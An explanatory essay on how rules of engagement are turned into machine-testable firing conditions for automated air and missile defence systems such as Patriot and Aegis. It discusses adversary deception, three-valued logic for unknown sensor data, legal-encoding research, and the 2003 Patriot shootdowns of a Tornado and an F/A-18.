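# Writing engagement rules for automated defensive weapons that withstand deception and provocation

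## Automated defensive weapons and the rules that govern their fire

An automated defensive weapon combines sensors, a computer and a gun or missile launcher to protect a ship, a base or a city from incoming missiles, aircraft, drones or boats. It fires, or recommends that its crew fire, when the sensor data meet conditions that people set beforehand. Armed forces have used such weapons for more than forty years. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of how much control operators have over these weapons, cites an estimate that 89 states operate air defence systems of some kind.

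Three American systems are the usual examples. Patriot, the US Army's ground-based missile battery, has been in service since 1984 and shoots at aircraft and short-range ballistic missiles. Aegis connects the radars, computers and missiles of the US Navy's cruisers and destroyers. Phalanx is a radar-directed 20 mm Gatling gun that ships carry as their last defence at close range. Kunstmann (2025) notes in *Close-in Weapons Systems* that the Navy has also adapted Phalanx for use on land against rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds.

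Rules of engagement (ROE) are orders from a competent authority stating when, where and how forces may use force. Commanders and lawyers write them in prose, for people to read. A computer cannot act on prose, so somebody has to supply an engagement rule as well: the machine-testable conditions under which the weapon fires, recommends firing or holds fire. (Aegis crews call theirs doctrine statements.)

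### From radar echo to second shot

*Battle Group Operations*, Phillips's 1981 introduction to fleet air defence, illustrates the sequence with a hostile missile launched at a group of warships from 100 nautical miles away. At Mach 3, the missile would arrive in about three minutes.

A radar detects an object by picking up its echo. A single echo gives only a dot, so the computer joins successive echoes into a track, the system's running record of one object's position, speed and assigned identity. Several sensors can feed the same track. The US Navy training text *Phalanx Close-in Weapon System (CIWS)* describes the Ship Self-Defense System, which combines radar detections with data from receivers that pick up the object's own emissions and from identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio challenge to which a friendly craft's transponder returns a coded reply. The computer then works from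 the track, so if the track is wrong, every later step is wrong too, however good the rule.

Classification determines what kind of thing the object is, such as a missile, a fighter, an airliner or a flock of birds, and identification determines whose it is. Military doctrine often puts both under combat identification, which the U.S. Air Force's *Counterair Operations* divides into three levels: friend, foe or neutral; type of platform; and intent. A radar can measure speed and height directly, but a person or a program has to infer intent. The resulting picture must be "sufficient to support an engagement decision", a standard well short of certainty.

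The next step is the engagement decision. In Phillips's example, the group must evaluate the threat, decide whether to engage, choose the ship that will shoot and pass it the order. The engagement rule applies at this step. The computer compares the track's speed, height, heading, range and identity with the rule's conditions and produces one of three outputs: fire, recommend firing, or hold. Rules also act earlier, though less visibly, because a condition or an operator has already given the track its identity. If an earlier step has labelled a friendly jet hostile, even a faultless firing rule will send a missile at it.

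After launch, the fire-control computer guides the interceptor to the target, but the crew may still be able to stop it. A Patriot operator can abort a missile in flight, according to *Patriot Wars* (2017) by Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who worked on the system for more than 35 years. Under *JP 3-01*, the US joint doctrine on air and missile defence, the order "cease engagement" stops further firing at a target but lets missiles already in the air continue. "Hold fire" also requires the crew to stop those missiles from intercepting, if technically possible.

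The last step is to assess whether the shot worked and whether the target needs another. Where there is time, doctrine favours shooting, looking and then shooting again, because this uses fewer interceptors than firing a salvo. The rules must also set when the weapon may fire again and how many rounds it may fire at one target.

All of this has to happen within the three minutes for every missile in the attack, and Phillips thought a battle group might have to run several dozen such sequences at once. At the same speed, a missile five nautical miles out, at the edge of what Phillips called the self-defence zone, is nine seconds from the ship, which is too little time for a crew to discuss anything. *The shield of the fleet* (Watermolen, 2025) describes how Aegis compresses the sequence into seconds by automating critical tasks.

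Both the speed and the number of incoming weapons push defenders towards automatic fire. Most drones are slow compared with missiles, but a swarm can present more targets than a crew can handle one at a time, and Defense One (2025) treated ever-larger swarms as a reason to take people out of the firing decision. The same article noted that a ship in open water is unlikely to hit bystanders when it shoots at a boat racing towards it. The case for automatic fire therefore depends partly on how empty the surroundings are, and it is much weaker for a base beside a city or under an airline route.

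### Manual, semi-automatic and automatic fire

Names for the firing modes vary between systems. What separates them in practice is what happens if the crew does nothing.

In manual mode, Phalanx finds the threat and displays a recommendation, and the operator fires the gun. In semi-automatic mode, the computer prepares the engagement, but a person must authorise it before a system such as Patriot will fire. If the crew does nothing in either mode, the weapon does not fire. In automatic mode, Patriot fires unless the operator halts the engagement, and Phalanx searches, selects, fires and assesses the kill without human input.

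Hawley's history of Patriot shows why the speed argument does not settle which mode to use. One of the contractor's engineers told him that the logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting at nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Little else flies there, and in a nuclear war the tolerance for error is very high. Patriot works lower down, among airliners, friendly jets and radar clutter. Hawley calls its algorithms "brittle" there, meaning they could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. The first batteries came with instructions not to use automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to it against Iraqi Scuds because ballistic missile engagements are too complex and too short for a person to take part in each step. The Army came to trust the mode more than Hawley thought it should. In 2003 Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado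 and a US Navy F-18.

So it can make sense to run the same battery automatically against one kind of target but not another. Patriot made this hard to do. Hawley complained that its automatic mode was close to all-or-nothing, with few points where an operator could influence the logic short of stopping it.

The name of a weapon's operating mode also does not show how much control the crew has. *Meaning-less Human Control* sets out five levels, from people deliberating over a specific target before they attack it to programs that select and attack targets with no human involvement. At one intermediate level the program needs a person's approval before it attacks, and at another it gives the person a limited time to veto the attack. The study found that this difference can disappear at machine speed. An operator with a few seconds and only the computer's own display to go on can approve the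 attack or fail to object, but it is hard to say what judgement either act adds. Hawley argues more bluntly that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic.

### Rules of engagement and weapons control status

Much of the US military's standing ROE is secret, but *Rules of Engagement* (2020), a chapter in a handbook for military lawyers, gives the unclassified definitions. US allies often understand self-defence differently, and the chapter tells lawyers to expect friction over it.

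A hostile act is an attack or other use of force against the defended side, including force that directly impedes the mission. Hostile intent is the threat of imminent use of force, which someone has to infer from conduct because no attack has happened yet. "Imminent" does not necessarily mean immediate. Forces judge imminence by assessing "all facts and circumstances" known to them at the time. This is a reasonable instruction for an officer, but a computer that holds a dozen numbers about each track cannot follow it.

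A unit may fire in self-defence in response to a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. Once the proper authority declares a force hostile, units may also attack its members without waiting for threatening behaviour. In the handbook's terms, the ground for firing then moves from conduct to status, so what an object belongs to matters more than what it is doing. An engagement rule may have to cover either ground, using speed and heading to judge conduct or identification to establish membership.

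Commanders adjust the required certainty about identity through the weapons control status, which *JP 3-01* defines in three settings:

- **Weapons free**: units may fire at any target that they have not positively identified as friendly.
- **Weapons tight**: units may fire only at targets that they have identified as hostile. This is the normal status.
- **Weapons hold**: units may fire only in self-defence or when proper higher authority orders it.

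"Weapons free" and "weapons tight" differ only in how they treat unidentified aircraft. Weapons free allows a battery to fire at them, so an aircraft must show that it is friendly to be safe. Weapons tight requires the defender to establish that an aircraft is hostile before firing. Suppose, for illustration, that a battery is tracking twenty aircraft, of which five are identified as friendly, two are identified as hostile and thirteen are unidentified. The battery may fire at two of them under weapons tight and fifteen under weapons free.

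The definition of weapons free mentions only friends, so it does not by itself protect a civilian airliner, which carries no military transponder and belongs to nobody's force. The airliner's protection comes from the accompanying phrase, "in accordance with current ROE". If the ROE protect neutral traffic but the people who program the weapon encode only the friend test, the weapon will not apply that protection.

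The status also has a gap, because units may defend themselves under all three settings. *Point Defense of Air Bases* (U.S. Air Force, 2025) restates this principle for drone defence. Under "free" and "tight", *JP 3-01* adds that a unit under direct threat from a missile of any type may normally engage it, "friend or foe". The exception is reasonable, since a missile about to hit a unit is dangerous whoever launched it. But it also means that a unit may fire on a track that looks like an incoming missile without applying the identity test.

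An opinion essay in The American Mind, *Machines Under Command*, argues that these three statuses already supply the framework that people want for autonomous weapons. A commander would choose the status to suit the surroundings, permissive in an emptied strait and restrictive in a crowded city, and would answer for the choice. The argument about responsibility has force, because each status is a decision made by an identifiable person. But a status determines less of what the weapon will do than the essay suggests. The essay treats weapons hold as a setting in which a person authorises each engagement, yet hold still permits fire in self-defence, which is most of what a defensive weapon does. More important, a status governs what may be done to a track given the identity assigned to it. It does not ensure that the identity is correct, and an intelligent opponent will try to make it wrong.

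### Two errors and four adversary aims

An automated defensive weapon can make two kinds of error. A wrong engagement is firing at something the weapon should not fire at, which is called friendly fire when the victim is on the firing side. A missed engagement is failing to fire at a real attacker. With a given set of sensors, reducing one kind of error tends to increase the other. Moving from "tight" to "free" lets fewer unidentified attackers through but puts more unidentified friendly forces at risk.

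Random errors alone would make this problem hard, but an adversary can also cause errors deliberately, for four distinct purposes.

| Adversary's aim | A way to pursue it | Result for the defender |
|---|---|---|
| Make the weapon hit a friend or civilian | Jam a friendly aircraft's IFF replies, or make its track resemble an attacker's | Wrong engagement with a victim |
| Make the weapon waste shots | Send decoys (cheap objects or signals that look like real targets) | Fewer rounds left for the real attack |
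| Make the weapon hold fire against a real attacker | Copy a friend's signals, or stay just outside the firing conditions | Missed engagement |
| Make the weapon fire at a real object when the firing itself serves the adversary | Send a craft that meets the conditions, in order to have it shot at | A shot that the rule permits and the adversary wanted |

The decoy row is an ordinary tactic. *JP 3-01* recommends it to American forces as a way to make an enemy use munitions on false targets.

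The bottom row differs from the others because the weapon may make no error. The object is real, the conditions for firing are met, and the shot goes where it should. But the engagement may then give an adversary a pretext for retaliation or reveal a radar's position. One stated purpose of ROE is to keep a force's own actions from causing escalation its side did not want. An engagement rule based only on the track cannot account for that risk.

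The weapons control status affects how hard it is for an adversary to achieve each aim. An attacker who wants to get through only has to remain unidentified under "tight", but must pass as a friend under "free", which is harder. An adversary who wants to cause friendly fire has an easier task under "free", where silencing a friendly aircraft's transponder is enough, than under "tight", where the aircraft must positively appear hostile. No setting protects against every aim, so a commander who changes the status to frustrate one plan may help another.

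A condition precise enough to restrain the weapon is also precise enough for an adversary to imitate or avoid, and better sensors reduce this problem without removing it. For example, a rule with invented numbers might tell the weapon to fire at any track within 10 kilometres that is closing faster than 250 metres per second, flies below 100 metres and has returned no valid friendly reply. This rule spares an airliner at cruising height and a helicopter flying at 60 metres per second. But an attacker who learns the numbers can send a missile at 240 metres per second, or bring one in at 150 metres and dive late. Someone who wants the weapon to fire can fly a cheap target drone at 260 metres per second and 90 metres. Lowering the speed threshold to 50 metres per second would catch the slower missile, but it would also make the helicopter a target if it flew below 100 metres with a failed transponder.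 Replacing the numbers with an instruction to fire at whatever seems threatening would give the computer nothing to test. Keeping the limits secret helps only for a time, because a patient observer can learn something about them from every shot and from every approach that draws no shot.

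## Turning rules of engagement into conditions a machine can test

No single profession can turn a written order into numerical conditions that a computer can check against a track. Lawyers know what the order permits, engineers know what the sensors can measure, and the commander answers for the result. Letendre (2020), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, advises commanders to bring lawyers and engineers together while they are still drawing up a weapon's requirements, because legal limits cannot be an afterthought in its design.

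### From a sentence to a list of tests

Suppose a ship receives this order: "The ship may engage any missile that poses an imminent threat to it, taking all reasonable precautions to avoid harming friendly forces and civilians." The drafters first mark every term the computer would have to evaluate. For each term, they look for something a sensor can detect that usually accompanies it, and they write down what this substitute misses.

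| Words in the order | What the computer can test (values invented) | What the test misses |
|---|---|---|
| "missile" | Speed above 200 metres per second and height below 300 metres | A fighter flying low and fast also passes; a missile diving from high up fails |
| "imminent" | Less than 60 seconds from the ship at its present speed | Danger that is certain but further off |
| "threat to it" | Present course passes within 500 metres of the ship | Whether anybody intends to hit the ship |
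| "friendly forces" | A valid coded reply to an IFF challenge | Friends with broken or jammed transponders |
| "civilians" | No known civilian aircraft within 2 kilometres of the line of fire | Aircraft that the ship has not detected or has misidentified |
| "all reasonable precautions" | Nothing | Everything |

"Missile" can be expressed fairly well as a speed test. The US Navy training text *Ship Self-Defense System (SSDS)* lists the slower anti-ship missiles at Mach 0.9, roughly 300 metres per second at sea level, and the faster ones at Mach 2 or more. A threshold of 200 metres per second is well below both speeds, so it catches both types. "Imminent" is better expressed as time to impact than as distance, because a time limit accounts for the target's speed. With a limit of 60 seconds, a Mach 0.9 missile meets the condition at about 18 kilometres and a Mach 2 missile at about 41. The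 test is still narrower than the order, since the US definition of an imminent threat does not require the threat to be immediate. Drafters can accept that if the crew remain free to fire manually at anything the rule leaves out.

The test for "threat" measures an object's path and speed, not whether it is dangerous. This causes few errors with missiles, because few harmless things fly straight at a warship at 300 metres per second. It would cause far more with small boats, which approach warships for all sorts of reasons.

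A machine cannot test whether "all reasonable precautions" have been taken, because no sensor measures reasonableness. The drafters have to choose specific limits, such as a clear zone 2 kilometres wide or a maximum of two missiles per target, and treat those as the precautions. They should record which numbers came from physics and which from judgement. Otherwise the next crew may take the 2 kilometres to be a property of the missile rather than somebody's view of acceptable risk.

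The word "may" in a rule of engagement is easy to overlook. An officer who may fire can also decide not to, for reasons nobody wrote down. A computer in automatic mode fires every time the conditions hold, so encoding the rule turns a permission into a standing instruction. Any reason for holding back that the drafters did not think of is lost.

### The parts of an encoded rule

Written out in full, the order might become the following rule, in which every value is again invented.

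```
RULE 7: INCOMING MISSILE

PLACE          Area K (open sea, no air routes)
TIME           06:00 to 18:00 today
ACTIVATED BY   the captain, or an officer whom the
               captain has named in writing

TARGET CLASS   C1  speed above 200 m/s
               C2  height below 300 m

MUST HOLD      M1  under 60 s from the ship
               M2  course passes within 500 m of the ship

FORBIDS FIRE   F1  the object is friendly
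               F2  another friendly or civilian aircraft is
                   within 2 km of the line of fire

ACTION         any C or M false, or any F true:
                   hold
               every C and M true, and every F false:
                   fire, two missiles at most
               anything else:
                   DEFAULT
```

The limits on place and time also let the drafters rely on facts that the computer cannot check for itself, in this case that no airliner has reason to be in Area K before six in the evening. Those facts may stop being true when the ship leaves the area or the time expires, so the rule lapses then.

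A condition that forbids fire can be restated as a condition required for fire. For example, forbidding fire when the object is friendly is logically the same as requiring that the object not be friendly. Drafters still have two reasons to list the forbidding conditions separately. When several rules are active at once, a prohibition in one may need to override a permission in another, and the computer can apply that priority only if drafters have labeled the prohibitions. The system may also need to treat the two lists differently when a sensor returns no result.

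The activation line links the rule to a person who is accountable for it. The action line must specify the kind of response the rule permits (fire, recommend firing or hold) and how many rounds it allows. It must also specify what happens when the computer cannot tell whether a condition is met. Drafters are most likely to leave this last part blank.

### Three tracks and the value "unknown"

A sensor does not always answer yes or no. A radar may lose a target's height, and jamming may drown out an IFF reply. So each condition needs three possible values, and the computer needs a way to combine them. The usual method, which logicians call strong Kleene logic, writes true as 1, false as 0 and unknown as ½. "Not" subtracts the value from 1, and "and" takes the smallest value in the list. For Rule 7 this gives

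*v* = min(C1, C2, M1, M2, 1 − F1, 1 − F2)

The weapon fires if *v* is 1 and holds fire if *v* is 0. If *v* is ½, it follows the default. Here ½ means "unknown", not a probability of 50 per cent.

F1 is true when the ship has received a valid coded reply. It is false when the ship has challenged the object three times, with working equipment and no jamming, and has received nothing. In every other case it is unknown.

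In this example, three tracks are on courses that pass close to the ship, and no other aircraft is near the line of fire. Track A is 40 seconds from the ship, flying at 300 metres per second, 15 metres above the water, and has not responded to three challenges. Track B is flying at 230 metres per second at a height of 10,000 metres, and jamming has prevented the IFF exchange. Track C has the same speed and distance as A but is flying 100 metres above the water, and jamming has also prevented its IFF exchange.

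| Condition | Track A | Track B | Track C |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 speed | true | true | true |
| C2 height | true | false | true |
| M1 time | true | true | true |
| M2 course | true | true | true |
| F1 friendly | false | unknown | unknown |
| F2 others near | false | false | false |
| *v* | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| Output | fire | hold | default |

An unknown is often harmless, as with Track B, because one false condition is enough to hold fire. The computer does not need to identify whose aircraft it is. Track C has no false condition, so the outcome depends on the default. A default of "hold" lets C through if it is a missile, and a default of "fire" kills the pilot if C is a friendly fighter coming home low. A commander makes the same decision on a larger scale when choosing between weapons free and weapons tight.

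The rule can refer the decision to the operator, but it must still specify "hold" or "fire" for when the operator's time runs out. Track C is 40 seconds away, so the rule could set the cutoff at 20 seconds before impact, which gives the crew 20 seconds to identify it. A Mach 2 missile that the radar first detects at 12 kilometres is less than 18 seconds from the ship. That is already past the cutoff, so the crew get no time and the system applies the last-resort default immediately.

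A rule can set different defaults for different kinds of missing data, because the consequences of guessing wrong differ. A drafter might let the weapon fire when the height is missing but everything else fits, and make it hold fire when the identity is missing.

The wording of a condition can also set a default. Suppose the drafters had written F1 as "the ship has received a valid friendly reply". Under jamming that statement is false because no reply has arrived, so Track C would score 1 and the ship would fire without reaching the default line. This wording treats silence as evidence of an enemy, even though in English it looks interchangeable with the actual one. An adversary with a jammer can exploit either version, shielding a missile if unknown means hold, or causing the ship to fire on its own side's aircraft if silence counts as unfriendly.

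### Aegis doctrine statements

The US Navy has used rules of this general kind for decades. The fullest public account is in Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), a book on autonomous weapons. Scharre visited the Navy's Aegis simulation centre for the book, guided by Captain Galluch, who had served on three Aegis ships before commanding the USS Ramage.

On an Aegis ship, a computer called Command and Decision controls the radar and weapons, and doctrine statements specify how it handles tracks that meet given conditions. Aegis has four settings for firing. Manual, Semi-Auto and Auto-Special broadly match the manual, semi-automatic and automatic modes of Patriot and Phalanx. The fourth, Auto SM, automates more of the preparation than Semi-Auto does, but a person must still act before a missile launches. Doctrine statements can assign different settings to different threats, for example Auto SM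 for aircraft and Auto-Special for cruise missiles, which give less warning.

The crew write these statements themselves. Months before a deployment, a board of the officers and senior enlisted sailors who work on Aegis considers the mission, the region and intelligence on likely threats, then recommends a set to the captain. A destroyer bound for the Persian Gulf may carry different statements from one bound for the western Pacific, because Iranian and Chinese missiles differ. The crew group the statements into packages and can activate a whole package with one button. Some packages are for situations in which people have time to study each contact, while others are for attacks with too many contacts for them to study individually.

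Only the captain may activate weapons doctrine, but the captain can delegate that power in writing to the tactical action officer, who runs the fight from the ship's combat centre. When the ship reaches its operating area, the crew run the doctrine statements against the real traffic to see whether anything there would set off a shot in peacetime. They do this with the Fire Inhibit Switch off. Until somebody turns the switch's key, no voltage can reach the weapons, whatever the software's output.

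In the simulated engagements that Scharre watched, the team took well under a minute to launch a missile in manual mode. Semi-Auto cut that time by more than half, and in Auto-Special the missiles launched within a few seconds of the key turning. Even in Auto-Special, the officer kept a hand on the key and turned it back after the shot. The key adds a required condition that, unlike speed or height, no signal from outside the ship can satisfy.

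Galluch wanted the automatic settings only for when a watch of ten or twelve people, already controlling fighters, fighting patrol boats and launching a helicopter, might miss a cruise missile coming in from another angle. Otherwise he was content to sail for months with none of them active, as long as they were written, tested and ready.

*Army of None* credits the Navy's Aegis community with nearly thirty years without another disaster like that of 1988, when the crew of the USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. But ships seldom switch on their firing doctrine, so this record is better evidence of crews' discipline in using it than of how the doctrine would behave if left on. Scharre also argues that well-written doctrine would not have fired at the airliner, which was on a commercial route and sending a transponder code. This is plausible,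 provided somebody had listed those facts as reasons to hold fire and the computer had attached the code to the right track.

Patriot crews in 2003 had nothing comparable. Designers had written the rules into Patriot's few modes years earlier, and the operators did not necessarily know the reasoning. The advocacy report *Hands on the Trigger* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026) argues that vulnerability to adversaries is a design problem and that the conditions for overseeing a system are largely set once it is fielded. This argument fits Patriot in 2003 better than Aegis, whose crews can rewrite a condition before every voyage. But they can do so sensibly only if the designers have told them what the system can and cannot do. The Navy's specification for combat-system manuals, *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, requires manuals to describe how crews enter doctrine by hand to adjust the system's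 automatic reactions. It also calls for a volume on the system's capabilities and limitations in manual, semi-automatic and automatic operation, to help crews develop their doctrine.

Ships without Aegis have a similar arrangement. According to GlobalSecurity.org's page *Ship Self Defense System [SSDS]*, that system can automate the whole sequence from detection to engagement, using one kind of statement for identification and another for engagement. Crews can therefore examine each kind separately.

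### Attempts to encode the law itself

Doctrine statements encode a captain's intentions about particular threats. Researchers have also tried to encode the legal limits themselves, so that a program can check any proposed action against them.

The best-known design is the ethical governor of Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, a software gate between the program that proposes an attack and the weapon that would carry it out. The gate opens only if the attack breaks no encoded prohibition and at least one encoded obligation calls for it, much as Rule 7 separates the conditions that forbid fire from those that must hold. Arkin and his colleagues demonstrated a prototype in computer simulation, which can test the gate's logic but not whether a real sensor would supply the right facts. *LAWS and the Law* (Schieman, 2024) recounts Arkin's moral argument that soldiers often break the laws of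 war, out of anger or fear among other causes, so a machine need only do better than they do.

A group at the US Naval Postgraduate School and two defence contractors asked whether they could prove, before a robot sets out, that its orders cannot lead it to break a constraint. In *Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework*, Brutzman, Blais and colleagues (2022) describe a mission as a chart of goals. Each goal can end in success, in failure, or with the vehicle recognising that carrying on would breach a constraint. This third outcome leads to a separate goal, which may be to consult a human commander before using lethal force. In the group's standard example, an underwater vehicle searches an area and collects a sample. The planners write such missions in the Autonomous Vehicle Command Language, a structured, human-readable format that software translates into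 working code.

For the proofs, the group converts the mission into an ontology, a formal list of the kinds of thing in a domain and the relations between them. A reasoning program can then check that the chosen vehicles are capable of the goals, that no vehicle violates a constraint on any path through the chart, and that at least one path might succeed. These are strong results about the plan, but they depend on a relation called *canIdentify*, by which the planners assert that a vehicle can recognise an approaching breach. The model does not cover how the vehicle would recognise one. A comparable proof for Rule 7 could establish that the ship never fires at a track whose F1 is true, but not that F1 is true of the right aircraft. The group's sea trials, with the underwater vehicles Phoenix and Aries, tested robot control, not weapons.

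Brutzman and colleagues also had trouble handling unknowns. They began with Prolog, a logic programming language, but gave it up because some queries might never have finished. They then moved to the Web Ontology Language (OWL), which treats a missing fact as unknown and not as false. If a rule requires every mission to have an approving commander and the file names none, an OWL reasoner will infer that some unnamed commander exists instead of reporting an error. It can also conclude that two entries with different names are the same thing. The group was exploring another tool, SHACL, to avoid both effects. A missing approval ought to stop a mission, so planners need to treat it as false, even though a jammed IFF reply is better treated as unknown.

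Neither a gate nor a mission chart resolves how much harm to civilians is too much. In 2022, Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, in *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, tackled that question by writing parts of international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in armed conflict, as formulas. They give each possible attack a number MA for the military advantage it should bring and a number IH for the incidental harm to civilians. The proportionality test then reads

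IH ÷ MA ≤ *p*

where *p* is the point beyond which the harm becomes excessive. A second formula covers the duty to minimise harm, and selects the option with the lowest ratio of IH to MA. A third applies when two targets offer about the same advantage, and picks the one that endangers civilians less.

Working through an example with numbers reveals choices that the prose leaves open. Suppose one option has an advantage of 10 and a harm of 2, and another has an advantage of 4 and a harm of 1. The harm-to-advantage ratios are 0.20 and 0.25, so the "minimising" formula selects the first option, which does twice the harm. There is a legal argument for this, since commanders need not give up too much advantage to spare civilians, but many people told to "minimise" harm would have chosen the second. The law also doesn't specify a value for *p*.

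The design separates the formulas from the estimates they use. People would score possible results, a learning program would extend the scores to new cases, and explicit tests that anyone can inspect would then apply the law. An inspector could see which test an attack passed, though not necessarily why the program gave the harm a score of 2. Kwik and colleagues offer this as a position paper. They did not build or test a system, and they list resistance to an opponent's interference as a requirement for others to meet. They also observe that the tests for incidental harm do not apply where no civilians are at risk, which matters a good deal for defensive weapons.

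### Whether following a rule takes judgement

Schieman, who teaches at the US Military Academy, thinks that all such projects underrate what following a law involves. He gives three reasons. First, laws range from those as specific as a computer command to those nearly as general as a moral principle. Second, the meaning of their words depends on shared usage. He cites a clause in the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions that requires "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian losses in operations at sea and in the air. The clause is very strict if the standard of reasonableness is high, and restrains almost nothing if it is low. Third, people apply several laws at once. The Geneva Conventions protect marked medical vehicles, yet rules of engagement in counter-insurgency campaigns have often let soldiers fire on unmarked vehicles, including some that were giving medical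 care. Working out how such rules fit together requires knowledge of their purposes and of past cases.

This is convincing against a machine that is supposed to read the laws of war and apply them anywhere. A narrow defensive rule is a more modest proposal, and Schieman's own categories help to defend it. He borrows the idea of a "maximally concrete" rule, one that nobody can understand without also knowing how to apply it, from the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre. "Speed above 200 metres per second" is such a rule. No word in Rule 7 is open to interpretation at the moment of firing.

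Schieman has some sympathy for the reply that a weapon need only act in accordance with the law, without understanding it. His main worry is that machines that learn from examples might pick up something that merely resembles the ban on targeting civilians, and nobody could look inside to check. He also doubts that learned systems cope with unfamiliar cases, and suspects that they may fall short for "all but the narrowest of tasks". The first worry does not apply to a written list of tests, which a lawyer can read line by line, and stopping a missile over open water is among the narrowest military tasks. The observation by Kwik and colleagues about empty surroundings also applies there, so there is much less of the weighing of harm that makes the law hard to apply.

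Rule 7 still depends on a judgement about what is "reasonable". The drawback is that somebody made that judgement weeks before the event, when choosing 2 kilometres, and without seeing the aircraft. A person on the spot can notice that a case is strange even if the strangeness doesn't show up in any of the six conditions, but Rule 7 can't react to it.

Schieman's point about rules in combination still applies when the rules are written as concrete conditions. Galluch's crews test their packages of statements partly to learn how the statements overlap. Suppose Rule 7 is active alongside a Rule 8 that forbids firing at anything inside an air corridor, and a missile comes down the corridor. If prohibitions always take precedence, the missile hits the ship, but if self-defence does, the corridor stops protecting an airliner once its track looks like a missile's. The drafters still have to decide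 which rule takes precedence, even though each is clear by itself.

So the objection grows stronger as the task widens. It is weak against a rule for fast, low objects closing on a ship in an empty sea, considerably stronger against a rule for slow drones near a harbour, and nearly decisive where the threat lies mainly in people's intentions.

### Rules of engagement as a way to regulate military AI

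ROE can also set limits on the automated system itself, as well as on the use of force. Tobias Vestner of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy proposes this in the Lieber Institute's *Rules of Engagement as a Regulatory Framework for Military Artificial Intelligence* (2024). ROE already combine political, military and legal considerations, commanders can write them for a single mission, and they state who may change which limit. Under Vestner's proposal, they would specify the zone in which operators may use an AI system, the tasks it may perform, time checks, and whether people control it directly, share control or only supervise. They could also require operators to refer unexpected events up the chain of command, and require a new legal review if the software develops new features.

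Several of these items, including a zone, a time limit and a named authority, are already parts of an encoded rule. They can be written into software almost unchanged, which makes ROE a practical place to set them. The duty to flag unexpected events is harder to encode, because somebody must first define "unexpected" in terms of something the system measures. The proposal offers a way to regulate through ROE but leaves most of that defining to others. It is also weak as public regulation, because armed forces keep many of their ROE secret and outsiders cannot check limits they are not allowed to read.

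ROE could still make policies specific enough to test. The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". "Appropriate" is as hard to test as "reasonable", but ROE could define it for a given mission. For instance, they could require a named officer to approve each shot at an aircraft but let the ship fire automatically at sea-skimming missiles. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a think-tank study, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the secretary of defense 90 days to issue an update to the directive and ordered a review every year after that.

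Vestner considers flexibility one of the main merits of ROE, because commanders can change them as a mission unfolds. Encoded rules are harder to update. A staff officer can extend Area K by 50 kilometres with one line of text, but someone must then check again that no air route crosses it.

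## Deciding how narrow the target criteria should be

The numbers in Rule 7 are invented, but the drafters of a real rule need a basis for theirs. One option is to cover every missile of a given kind that an enemy might conceivably own. Patriot's programmers did this for anti-radiation missiles, which home on a radar's transmissions, and in March 2003 a British Tornado jet met the criteria.

### The Tornado, 22 March 2003

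The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the Royal Air Force board of inquiry. Two Tornados were returning at night from a mission over Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The second had just begun its descent and was at about 18,000 feet when a Patriot missile hit it, killing the pilot and navigator.

The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their display indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The battery sent an IFF challenge and received no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired. The target was a Tornado jet. FlightGlobal, citing US Central Command's investigation, reports that the jet was 25 kilometres away and that the crew were monitoring up to 50 tracks. The American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed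 in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that Central Command, which ran the war, found no negligence and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within their rules of engagement.

The RAF board agreed that the crew had followed the rules of engagement and listed those rules among eight contributory factors. Patriot's computer recognised hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. The criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide, and a jet descending towards its base met them. The board thought the criteria should have been "much tauter" and based on the known threat from Iraq. It also found that the rules were not robust enough to stop a crew from firing in self-defence at a friendly aircraft that the computer had misclassified.

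Other things had to go wrong too. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave no cockpit warning. The battery had not loaded the codes for the simpler, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew depended on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. The board also judged that if the battery crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the track as the aircraft's path changed.

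The published summary does not give the flight profiles, so outsiders cannot check whether criteria fitted to Iraqi missiles would have excluded this descent. The board's reasoning still holds in general, because each missile added to the list widened the range of speeds, heights and dive angles that the computer would classify as hostile. Adding a missile that Iraq did not own put more friendly aircraft at risk without protecting anyone.

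### The F/A-18, 2 April 2003

Eleven days later, two US Navy F/A-18s were flying back to the carrier Kitty Hawk from central Iraq. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports Central Command's findings. A Patriot battery mistook one of the jets for an Iraqi missile and told the battalion's command centre, which also recorded its path as a missile track. Seconds later, another battery, nearer the front, made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for its own position. Each unit's report made the other units more confident. Two Patriot missiles destroyed the aircraft and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

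Accounts differ on whether the command centre ordered the launch. According to Central Command's summary, it did. Hawley, who later studied the shootdowns for the Army, describes something closer to an accident. By his account, batteries had put their launchers on standby after the loss of the Tornado, so that the automatic mode kept running but nothing would fire until somebody took a second look. The officer in charge at the command centre told the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only that they should prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first launcher to become ready fired.

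Hawley also says that there was no missile at the position the computer reported. Investigators later attributed the false track to electromagnetic interference between radars. The interceptor's own seeker searched for a ballistic missile near the predicted point and found the F/A-18.

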